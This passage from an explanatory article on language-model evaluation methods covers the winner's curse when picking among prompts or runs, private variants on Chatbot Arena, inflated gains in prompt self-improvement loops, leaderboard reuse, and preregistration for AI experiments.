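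In two other configurations, the harness had the model summarise earlier play, with a limit of 8,192 tokens for each summary. The model sometimes used all 8,192 on reasoning and returned nothing, which ended the run. The researcher raised the limit to 65,536 tokens and replaced one run that had ended this way.

| Run that counts | Levels cleared | Score | Share of the gap due to returned reasoning | Does the prediction hold? |
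|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run under the original rules | 5 of 6 | 71.43 | 35% | No |
| Replacement run | 3 of 6 | 18.06 | 57% | Yes |

The change made technical sense, and the harness's developers later removed the same limit because of the same failure. But the researcher made the change after seeing how many levels the first run had cleared. The lower score does not show that the larger limit hurt, because another configuration scored 58.17 and 18.11 in two runs of the same game. With only one counted run per configuration and game, the prediction is best regarded as undecided.

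Readers can reach that judgement because the paper gives both results and records the date of the change, the reason for it and what the researcher already knew. An amendment log needs all of these. A change made before anyone has seen a score is much less worrying than the same change made afterwards. For example, the researcher later added a repeat of another experiment on a second provider's model, planned after the first model's results but before any output from the second. The paper reports the repeat as a replication and does not count it among the confirmatory tests.

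Zhu and Zhang chose a stricter remedy in their follow-up experiments. When a provider's rate limit turned out to be lower than their plan assumed, they stopped after 238 attempts, wrote and froze a new plan, and started again, excluding all 238 attempts from the results. Restarting keeps all the evidence under one protocol, but it costs more as runs get longer. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, the runs in the two configurations with the faulty limit cost about $218 in total. The researcher kept most of them, so three of the eight counted runs in those configurations used the old limit and five used the new one.

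### Runs from an older version

Those three runs are historical in a minor sense, because they were made before the researcher changed the harness. Evaluators can pool such runs with the new ones, re-score their stored outputs, run the old models again or archive the results.

Pooling is safe only if the change cannot have affected any result, as when a team renames a column in its log. Otherwise the combined rate, like the invented team's 41.2%, is not the rate for either version. A team could run a few tasks under both versions to see whether the results agree, but a small comparison can easily miss a difference of several percentage points.

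Re-scoring works if the change affects only what happens after the model has finished, so the evaluator should ask whether it could have altered anything the model received while working.

| What changed | Can the evaluator re-score stored outputs? |
|---|---|
| The reference answer, the grading rubric or the way the scorer extracts answers | Yes |
| Which runs the denominator includes | Yes, if the records include failed runs |
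| Tests that the agent never saw | Yes, if the evaluator saved the agent's final files |
| A shorter limit on actions | Usually, by cutting off the log |
| A longer limit on time, actions or tokens | Not for runs that the old limit stopped |
| The prompt, tools, environment or feedback | No |

Singh and Vempati could re-score their old responses after correcting the check for a folder name, because the models had never seen the check. Re-scoring can't help with GPT-5.2's empty responses in Gringras's main run, because they contain no answer to score. Of the 86 empty responses, 85 had used the full limit of 2,048 tokens, so finding out what the model would have said with a higher limit requires a new run.

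A shorter limit is easier to apply after the runs are finished. In *When the harness decides success*, some runs reached a 12-hour time limit because the model's service was slow, so the researcher also scored every run on its first 150 actions. This reduced the gap between the two harnesses from about 63 points to 54. The shorter limit fairly compares the same early stretch of play, but it doesn't show how the model would have played under a stated limit of 150 actions, when it might have explored less.

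A grader model used for re-scoring can also grade the same response differently a second time. Zhu and Zhang's judge gave a different ranking for 22 of 100 identical requests. If an evaluator grades old responses this month and compares the new grades with last year's, part of the difference may come from the grader. It is better to grade old and new responses together, several times each, with the same version of the grader.

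When re-scoring isn't possible, running the old model again gives the best comparison. METR did this with Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. Its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes on the old collection of tasks to 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one. Because the model was the same, the increase of 31 minutes, about 11%, reflects the new measurement and perhaps chance variation. If METR had kept the old figure and measured only later models on the new tasks, a later model with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes would have looked about 11% better than Claude Opus 4.5 without being any better.

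Epoch AI reset its SWE-bench Verified results with version 2.0.0 of the evaluation instead of continuing the old series. The benchmark's name stayed the same, so readers mainly need a version number beside each score to avoid comparing old results with new ones. The drawback of a reset is that any model the evaluator doesn't run again drops out of the comparison.

Sometimes nobody can rerun the old model because the provider has retired it, as happened with DeepSeek-V3.1 in Sarkar's study, or has changed the service behind the same name. Even if nothing has changed, a rerun won't reproduce the old outputs exactly. Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests to four providers in repeated sessions. Two sessions on the same day typically agreed on 74% to 88% of the rankings, depending on the provider. A small difference between an old run and a new one is therefore weak evidence that the new version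 matters.

Researchers can still use archived runs to decide what to test next. Zhu and Zhang first attributed their judge's 78% agreement to changes in the service overnight. To test this, they sent the 100 requests again in each of ten new sessions over two days. Median agreement was 80.5% between sessions on the same day and 80.0% between sessions on different days, so waiting overnight made almost no difference. They did not pool the 100 old replays with the 1,000 new requests, and they show the old figure only as a reference line on a chart, where it falls within the range of the new same-day results.

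An archived run is much weaker evidence if nobody can reconstruct how it was made. Nineteen of Zhu and Zhang's early runs relied on configuration files stored outside the runs' own folders, and some of those files later changed. Zhu and Zhang found no sign of a mismatch, but they could no longer recover the exact settings, so they treat every conclusion from those runs as exploratory. From that phase, they cite as primary evidence only the two runs whose exact settings they had stored in the runs' own folders.

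## How far choosing among runs inflates a result

An evaluator who tries several prompts on the same tasks usually reports the one with the highest score. Part of that score is luck, even if every run was valid and the denominator is right. The expected amount of luck depends on how many prompts the evaluator tried, how noisy each score is and how much the prompts' true performance differs.

### The best of ten equal prompts

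Suppose the invented team writes ten prompts for one model and tests each on 200 tasks. Suppose also that the prompts are equally good, and that with any of them the model would solve 50% of all tasks of this kind. Each score is then the true rate plus a random error, and the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points

A single score is right on average, because it is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest of ten scores is too high on average, because the luckiest prompt wins. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

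expected best score = true rate + σ × κ

Here σ is the standard error, and κ is the average value of the largest of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws κ is about 1.54, so the best score is about 5.4 points too high. The team would report roughly 55% for a prompt no better than the other nine.

The errors would be independent if each prompt had its own 200 tasks, but evaluators normally use the same tasks for every prompt. If those tasks happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which does not help one prompt beat another. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, therefore divide each error into a part that all candidates share and a part that belongs to one candidate. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the candidate's own part makes up 1 − ρ of the variance, and only this part affects which prompt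 wins:

expected excess = σ × √(1 − ρ) × κ

With a correlation of 0.75, the square root is 0.5, so the excess falls from 5.4 points to 2.7. The shared error can still make all the scores too high or too low, but it averages out to zero.

| Prompts tried | κ | Excess with independent errors | Excess with a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
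| 4 | 1.03 | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.9 points | 4.4 points |

The first few extra prompts add the most to the excess. Going from one prompt to four adds more than going from ten to 100, so a team that tried only a few versions can't assume that the inflation is negligible. Adding tasks reduces the excess, but halving it takes four times as many tasks.

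Prompts usually differ in quality, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a better prompt. Suppose the true rates of the ten prompts have a standard deviation of two points, and the tasks are shared as before. By Hu and Tang's formula, the winner will score about 4.1 points above the average prompt, of which about 2.3 come from a better prompt and 1.8 from luck. The team is right to use the winning prompt but should expect a lower score on new tasks.

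Choosing among runs also biases comparisons between models. If the team tries ten prompts on its own model and only one on an equally good rival, its own model will appear 2.7 points better on average, or 5.4 if the errors are independent. Reporting the full number of tasks and runs for both of the set-ups it reports would not reveal that the team tried more prompts on its own model.

Trying many versions also produces false discoveries. A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when a change has no effect. If the team tests ten useless changes independently, the chance of at least one false positive is

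1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The chance of at least one false positive is lower when the tests share tasks, because their errors tend to go the same way. A common correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For ten independent tests, the threshold becomes 0.5%, and the chance of any false positive falls to 4.9%. This works only if the team counts every test it ran, including the ones it left out of the paper.

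### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Companies can choose among whole models in the same way. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and its opponents' strength.

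Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these comparisons. They found that some companies tested several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, along with 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Some members of the team had submitted models to the leaderboard for Cohere, which competes with these companies.

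Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they simulated the advantage of picking the highest-scoring variant. They gave a family of variants an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants grew. In their summary of findings, they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but in the main text they report about 50 points from 20. These figures are hard to reconcile because, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second only about 27.

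They also tested this live by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the intervals overlap. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and two identical copies would typically differ by about 12. The gap of 17 is therefore ordinary noise, but a provider that published only the higher score would still benefit. On average, the better of two such copies would score 6 points too high, and the best of 27 would score about 22 too high.

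In a second live test, two different candidates for the final version of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. This test is closer to what companies do, but part of the 38-point gap may come from a real difference in quality.

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula for the best of k, that corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points. Arena pointed out that the intervals in the live test overlap. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider may submit private variants if there is capacity.

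Much of the dispute over the size of the gain is about how widely the variants' scores spread. With a standard error between 5 and 11 points, noise alone would raise the top score among ten variants by about 8 to 17 points, far less than 100. A gain of 100 would require real differences in how much voters like the variants, and most of it would then be a true improvement on this leaderboard. Arena thinks it is good to help providers find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that a provider with many attempts can overtake a rival whose models are better on average but who submits only one. They also worry that companies will select for the tastes of Arena's voters instead of general quality.

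New votes can remove the luck. Arena promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release. Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), drops the threshold of 10. The score of any model tested anonymously stays preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes, but the policy gives no number.

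How much new votes correct an inflated score depends on whether the old votes still count. If a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and Arena pools those votes with 2,000 new ones, the excess falls only to about 6.6 points. If the final score uses only votes cast after release, the excess disappears.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every private score permanently and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. The 2026 policy still allows several variants per model and shares the private results only with the provider. So even with fresh votes, readers can't tell whether a published model was the only candidate or the best of 27.

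### One experiment with 2,430 versions

A researcher who studies how models behave has even more to choose from, because there may be no standard tasks or scoring rules. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrates this with anchoring, people's tendency to estimate higher after seeing a high number and lower after seeing a low one. A researcher has to settle many details to test whether language models do the same, and Vaccaro ran every combination of options for six of them.

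| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Model, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families | 9 |
| System prompt (human-like persona, incentive or none) | 3 |
| Distance of the anchor from a plausible answer | 3 |
| Way of presenting the anchor | 3 |
| Question to estimate | 5 |
| Treatment of outliers | 2 |

The options combine to give 2,430 versions of one experiment. Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index for each version. Zero on this index means no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, meaning the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all show human-like anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check, even though most of the other versions would have given a different result.

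Noise explains some of this range. Even if anchoring did not exist in language models, the largest of 2,430 independent estimates would lie about 3.5 standard errors above zero. But the effect may also really differ between models and questions, in which case more runs would not remove the differences between versions. A selected result can therefore be accurate for one model, prompt and question but misleading about language models in general. Vaccaro describes the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models are prone to anchoring.

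Researchers have similar freedom in experiments with people, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many versions they can try. Another version of an AI experiment may take seconds and cost cents, and the discarded versions don't appear in the paper. Vaccaro therefore proposes a preregistration template that includes the history of pilot tests. A researcher can also publish the full range of results, as Vaccaro did, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the researcher's choices.

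### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Software can now choose among runs without a person. In a self-improvement loop, a model proposes changes to its own instructions, the software scores each changed version on a small set of tasks, and the best version replaces the current one if it scores higher. The log then shows a series of improvements.

This rule inflates results even when the loop tests only one candidate at a time. Suppose a new instruction is worse than the old one by exactly one standard error. The loop will usually reject it, but will accept it when measurement error favors it by enough to hide the loss. Hu and Tang calculate that when the loop accepts such a change, the measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. Harmful proposals were common in their experiments. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites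 improved on the current version, depending on the model and task.

To measure the inflation, Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, proposing four versions in each round. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). This loop chose instructions using 16, 64 or 256 items, and the researchers measured true performance on 600 items that the loop never used. They wrote down the design and hypotheses before starting.

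The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the held-out items with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. On Banking77, loops with 16 items logged steady progress, with an average gain of 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below the starting level, so the instructions had not improved.

These runs also test the theory. Hu and Tang used the noise in the scores and the results of an earlier pilot to predict how much the measured gains would be inflated for changes that loops accepted in the first round. With 16 items, the predicted inflation averaged 9.0 points and the observed inflation averaged 9.1. With 64 items, the averages were 3.8 predicted and 3.2 observed. Some predictions were further off, such as the one for Banking77, which was 7.0 points when the observed inflation was 12.9. The theory therefore gives a rough idea of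 the inflation but can't reliably correct an individual result.

The theory no longer applies directly in later rounds, because the loop reuses the same items. Part of the current instruction's score comes from luck on those items, and a new instruction has to beat that score. This may stop the loop from accepting some bad changes, but the reported score still includes that luck.

Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, an existing program that uses failures to improve prompts. GEPA selected prompts using 16 items for a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B.

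| Task | Gain on the 16 selection items | Gain on 600 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

The selected TREC prompt was much better than the original, although its selection score showed twice the real gain. The other two gains were almost entirely luck. The GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so these figures do not mean that its published results are inflated. They show what would happen if someone reported the selection scores instead.

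Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting changes: significance tests, a rule based on earlier pilot results, and choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half. None produced better final instructions overall than keeping whichever version scored higher.

Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused items did more to correct the reported gain. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection items normally uses. But the remaining error is still as large as many of the gains reported for such loops, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred items.

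### Correcting for selection after prompt tuning

Holding out some tasks before tuning gives an unbiased score, but the score from a single split can be off by chance, and splitting leaves fewer tasks for both tuning and scoring. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method that uses many splits. It starts after tuning, and it requires a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of tasks that were not used in tuning.

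SIREN randomly splits the pool of tasks into two halves. Prompts that score better on one half get more weight. SIREN then measures each prompt's accuracy on the other half and takes the weighted average. It repeats this with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results. Within a split, no task is used both to set the weights and to measure accuracy, so the same lucky tasks can't raise both a prompt's weight and its measured accuracy.

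SIREN also gives a confidence interval. A task can affect the result by changing the weights or the measured accuracy, and SIREN estimates each task's combined effect. It then repeatedly gives the tasks random weights and records how much the result changes. An ordinary interval around the winner's score ignores the uncertainty about which prompt would have won on other tasks.

Xu and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models by random search and with DSPy, a software package for optimising prompts, at four budgets. This gave 176 combinations of model, subject, tuning method and budget. They compared the results of several reporting methods against a reference value from 100,000 random splits. The table shows each reporting method's average difference from that reference in percentage points.

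| Subject and tuning method | Best prompt on the whole pool | Best prompt on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The comparison favours SIREN because the reference applies SIREN's own weighting rule. SIREN looks far more accurate, and it agreed with the reference on whether tuning had helped in 167 of the 176 combinations, against 109 for the best prompt on the whole pool. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods differ from the reference partly because of real errors and partly because they report something different.

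With the setting used in the paper, SIREN's weighting rule gives similar weights to good and bad prompts. If one prompt solves 40% of tasks and another solves 30%, their weights are about 52.5% and 47.5%. SIREN would then report about 35%, although a team that deployed the better prompt would get 40%. A gap of several points between the best prompt's score and SIREN's figure may therefore be a real advantage of using that prompt.

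The two middle columns of the table give a better idea of the inflation. Both methods pick a single winner, but only the first scores it on the same tasks used to choose it. Their scores differ by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four rows. That is probably slightly more than the inflation, because choosing on half the tasks finds the best prompt less often. Selection after tuning inflated the score by about a point here, much less than in Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items. Even an error that small matters when tuning improves a model by only a point or two.

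A team can also reduce this inflation by stopping earlier. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) advise researchers to decide in advance how closely a model must agree with human labels, and to stop refining a prompt once it reaches that level. This limits how many attempts they choose among.

### Why reused leaderboards have often held up

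Choosing among results does not always do serious harm. Developers keep whatever raises their score, but years of this have not made popular benchmarks useless. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites studies in which researchers collected new test images for well-known vision benchmarks. Accuracy on the new images changed, but the relative progress of the models largely remained. The paper also cites an analysis of more than a hundred competitions on the machine-learning platform Kaggle, which found little sign of severe overfitting from repeated use of the leaderboard.

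The winner's curse is compatible with these findings. On a test of 10,000 items, the best of ten equal models with an accuracy of 50% would score only about 0.8 points too high if their errors were independent, and 0.4 points too high if their errors had a correlation of 0.75. If successive models improve by several points, an excess of that size rarely changes their order. On a benchmark of 50 agent tasks, however, the noise is 14 times as large, so the excess could change the order.

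Another explanation comes from the computer scientists Blum and Hardt, who proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder. It updates the displayed score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Most submissions therefore give developers almost no information about the hidden test items to exploit. An ordinary leaderboard gets much the same protection when developers respond only to convincing improvements. With this protection, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

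Allouah and Duchi show that the protection weakens when a leaderboard has many criteria. A benchmark might report separate scores for coding, mathematics, safety and cost, and let users decide how to weight them. A model that is mediocre under one weighting can then be the best under another, so many more submissions set some kind of record, and each record gives developers information about the test items.

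They prove that, in the worst case, the number of test items needed rises exponentially with the number of criteria, until it grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Raising the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. The number of criteria needed to reach this worst case grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

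To see whether real benchmarks are vulnerable, Allouah and Duchi attacked four collections of language-model tasks. They submitted thousands of random rules for deciding which of two models should answer each question, and used the leaderboard's feedback to combine the rules into a final system. In one version, the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. In the other, it revealed a submission's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task.

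With feedback on all tasks, the final system ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 95% of trials on average. With only the overall score, this happened in 49%. The difference was largest on HELM Lite, where the rate was 99% with feedback on all tasks and 0.8% with only the overall score. Reporting only an overall score therefore gives an attacker less information, but it doesn't guarantee protection.

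Ordinary developers do not submit thousands of random combinations to deceive a leaderboard, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work runs into this problem. Their result undermines one reason to expect simple leaderboards' good record to continue on benchmarks with many scores, but it does not show that rankings on those benchmarks are already wrong.

### When the best of several attempts is an honest result

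Using several attempts does not inflate a result if the claim is about several attempts. A programming assistant might write ten solutions, run the user's tests on each and return one that passes. Its success rate with ten attempts is a property of the product, and an evaluator can measure it by allowing ten attempts at every task.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a single attempt, and an evaluator runs it ten times on 200 tasks. The same runs can give three different figures.

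| Claim | Expected figure |
|---|---|
| Average success rate of the ten runs | 30% |
| Success rate of the best run | About 35% |
| Share of tasks solved in at least one run | About 97% |

The 35% is inflated if the evaluator presents it as what the model achieves in one run, because a new run would score 30% on average. The 97% is accurate as long as the paper states that it allows ten attempts per task. It comes from 1 − 0.7¹⁰, the retry formula with ten attempts instead of two. If the model always solved the same 30% of tasks and never solved the others, ten attempts would still give 30%, so evaluators have to measure the benefit of extra attempts for each model.

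A score based on the best of ten attempts describes a usable system only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. In programming, the user's own tests may be enough. If the evaluator picks the right answer using the benchmark's answer key, the score shows that the model can produce a correct answer, but a user without the key may not be able to find it among nine wrong ones. Extra attempts also take time and money, and a fair comparison gives every model the same number of attempts.

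On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test, a set of mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in the run with a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts. The fixed-budget figure is better for comparing models, provided that the others had the same budget. Two is a small count, though, and another run under the same conditions might well give a different result.

If the five solutions are correct, the model has solved five problems however many attempts it took, because failed attempts don't invalidate a correct proof. The count shows what the model has managed to do so far, but a success rate also requires the number of attempts on each problem, including the failures. Comparing the count with a rival's result from a single run would be unfair.

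## Whether disclosure is enough or the plan must be fixed in advance

To judge whether a result is the best of several tries, readers need to know how many tries there were, and often only the evaluator knows. Some researchers think it is enough to publish a full account of the runs alongside the results. Others want evaluators to preregister the plan before the data exist.

### Publishing every run

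On the disclosure view, a paper should give the number of runs attempted, scored and excluded, explain each exclusion and make the logs available. The evaluator can still change the plan when something breaks, and readers who disagree with the paper's denominator can recalculate the results with another.

Disclosure also takes little effort when the harness records the details automatically. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) propose that harnesses write a file of such details after every run. They found many omissions but no false statements in the papers they examined, so they expect automatic records to help more than stricter peer review.

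One objection is that nobody will read so much material. Zhu and Zhang's ledger covers 52,988 request attempts, which would take about 22 working weeks to read at one minute each. Vaccaro similarly argues that reviewers often don't check published code because they have deadlines and rerunning experiments costs money.

Readers don't have to read every log, though. A short table of counts is enough to recalculate a success rate, and software can search the rest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using keyword searches and language models to find refusals or cheating in transcripts, with people checking a sample of the language models' findings. These searches work for problems that someone has thought to look for.

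Omitted runs are a harder problem because the published logs don't show them. Suppose the invented team tries ten prompts and publishes complete logs of the 212 attempts it made with the best one. The logs are genuine and the counts add up, so they look like the logs of a team that tried only one prompt. Rerunning the chosen prompt on the same tasks wouldn't expose the selection, because a prompt that happens to suit those tasks will suit them again.

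Vaccaro therefore distinguishes reproducibility from credibility. A result is reproducible if someone else can run the same procedure and get the same numbers, but it is credible only if the researchers did not pick the procedure because it gave those numbers.

### What researchers commit to

Vaccaro's preregistration template is for experiments that study how AI models behave. Researchers fill it in before they collect data for the main experiment.

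| Part of the plan | What the researchers state |
|---|---|
| Models and settings | Exact model version, full text of the prompts, and limits on tokens, time and retries |
| Development history | How many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses |
| Exclusions | What they will do with malformed, refused or filtered responses |
| Main analysis | The primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it |
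| Grader model, if any | Its version and prompt, and what happens when graders disagree or refuse |
| Robustness checks | Every prompt, model and setting they will compare |

The development history addresses the ten-prompt problem. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one. That isn't misconduct, but readers should know about it.

Researchers also label each analysis as confirmatory (testing a hypothesis stated in advance) or exploratory (looking for new hypotheses). They can still report a surprising result, but not as something they predicted. For robustness checks, they must report every model and prompt they listed in advance. A finding that holds in all three models a team named beforehand is much stronger than one that holds in three of six when the paper mentions only those three.

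A plan can include decisions that depend on early results, as long as the researchers write the rule before seeing those results. In one of Vaccaro's examples, a team will switch to harder questions from a backup set if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

Preregistration doesn't replace the counts. Researchers can't predict how many runs will fail or decide in advance how to classify every crash, so readers still need the list of exclusions and the logs.

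### Objections to preregistration

Planning everything in advance takes time, and a team may have to report an analysis that it later recognises as poor. Vaccaro accepts these drawbacks as less serious than a literature whose false-positive rate nobody knows. A team can still depart from its plan if it says so and explains why.

The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that fixing a plan in advance has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They think a plan is useful mainly when high costs limit how many versions a researcher can try. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, that researchers need some other restraint when cost doesn't limit them. Reviews of published studies are a precedent for registering plans, since anyone can reanalyse the literature at little cost, and registries for such reviews now have wide support.

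Low cost makes it easier to cheat, because a researcher can run the whole experiment privately, find a version that works and then register it as if it were new. Vaccaro's template includes a statement that data collection has not begun and a development history, but a dishonest researcher can lie in both. Vaccaro replies that a dated record makes lying riskier, especially if the researcher must also share raw outputs. That is a fair reply about deliberate fraud, but the template probably does more to help honest researchers, who might otherwise forget how many versions they tried or not think the number worth mentioning.

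The registered model may also disappear or change before the experiment starts. Recording the exact version and access date lets readers see that this may have happened, but it doesn't restore the original model. A plan can name a substitute in advance so the team doesn't choose one after seeing how several candidates perform.

A registered plan also covers only one of many reasonable versions of an experiment. Vaccaro's own simulation, with 2,430 versions of one experiment, shows how much the choice can matter. Researchers can instead register a set of versions and a rule for combining the results. This costs more, but when experiments are cheap, researchers can run many versions.

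Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the paper with the plan. Gringras himself listed his departures from the IatroBench registration, including the use of pilot scores. If he hadn't, a reader would have had to find the registration and check it line by line to discover them.

The evidence that preregistration works comes mainly from research on people. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Registration could cause this difference by reducing selective reporting, but researchers choose whether to register, and those who do may be more careful anyway or study different questions.

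### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Private piloting is possible because the researcher can already use the model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to prevent it. Researchers develop their procedure on current models and register it with a list of eligible future models. They then run the main analysis on the first eligible model released. They can't have tuned the procedure to that model, because it wasn't available when they registered it.

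The method is meant to stop p-hacking, which is trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. It can work only if a prompt that produces a false result on one model often doesn't produce one on the next. Thomas and colleagues tested this with two tasks where they knew there was no effect.

In the first task, a model judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by a person or by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before language models were widely available to the public, so none should be AI-written. In the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. Nothing happened between the two days to change what people ate, and in the full dataset people ate fewer calories on the second day half the time.

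Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations that a dishonest researcher might use to get the model to find many AI-written reviews, or to find that people ate less on the second day. Some changed the wording, for example by describing the second day as a follow-up on which people might have chosen healthier food. Others added worked examples, changed the randomness of the output or put ten items in one prompt. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

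They first ran the configurations on 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On March 25, 2026, they registered the configurations, thresholds, exclusion rules and criteria for eligible models. They then tested six more models. The first, Grok 4.20, was released six days after the registration and was used for the confirmatory test. The other five were used for exploratory follow-up.

For every hack, they checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model released.

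| Comparison | Successful hacks | Also succeeded on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 6 (26%) |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 12 (27%) |
| Peer reviews, preregistered test | 1 | 0 |
| Food diaries, preregistered test | 6 | 1 |

About three-quarters of the hacks failed on the next model. The preregistered test had a similar result, with one success in seven, but a sample that small is consistent with a true success rate plausibly from 3% to 51%. Even that range assumes the seven cases are independent, and they may not be, because they all come from the same pair of models.

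The thresholds for calling a result a "hack" are low. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a standard significance test would require 59%, but they used lower thresholds to detect small shifts. Only two of the 44 food-diary hacks reached 59%, and neither configuration reached it again on the next model.

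The published results cover every model and configuration, so readers can also check how often configurations crossed the threshold when they had not done so on the previous model. For the food diaries, this happened in 31 of 129 cases (24%), close to the 27% for successful hacks. Picking a configuration that had worked before gave hardly any advantage, so the method removed nearly all the benefit of searching. Most of these hacks probably crossed a low threshold by chance.

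For the peer reviews, by contrast, configurations that had worked on one model succeeded on the next in 26% of cases, compared with 10% (16 of 163) for those that had failed, so some of the effect carried over. Putting ten reviews in one prompt, for example, crossed the threshold on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in succession. The method makes that kind of hack less reliable but doesn't prevent it.

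Twenty models and 11 configurations give 220 combinations per task, but only 197 produced usable results for the reviews and 184 for the diaries. Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced none for either task. Under the registered rules, the team reran an invalid output once with the same settings, dropped it if it failed again, and discarded any result with more than half of its outputs invalid. When the next model had no usable result for a configuration, they used the model after it for the comparison.

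Thomas and colleagues also departed from their plan by adding GPT-5.4, which came out shortly before the registration but was not on the registered list of earlier models. They disclosed this in a footnote and said that it did not affect the confirmatory analysis. But the seven hacks in the preregistered test are the ones that had worked on GPT-5.4. If the comparison had started from GPT-5.3 Chat, the next most recent model, it would have included five hacks, none of which worked on Grok 4.20. The change slightly weakened the team's own result, and readers can work this out only because the paper includes all the figures.

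A determined researcher could look for configurations that are more likely to carry over to new models. Thomas and colleagues simulated researchers who registered either the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of these hacks still failed on the next model. Within a single company's models, at least half failed, though some companies had few cases.

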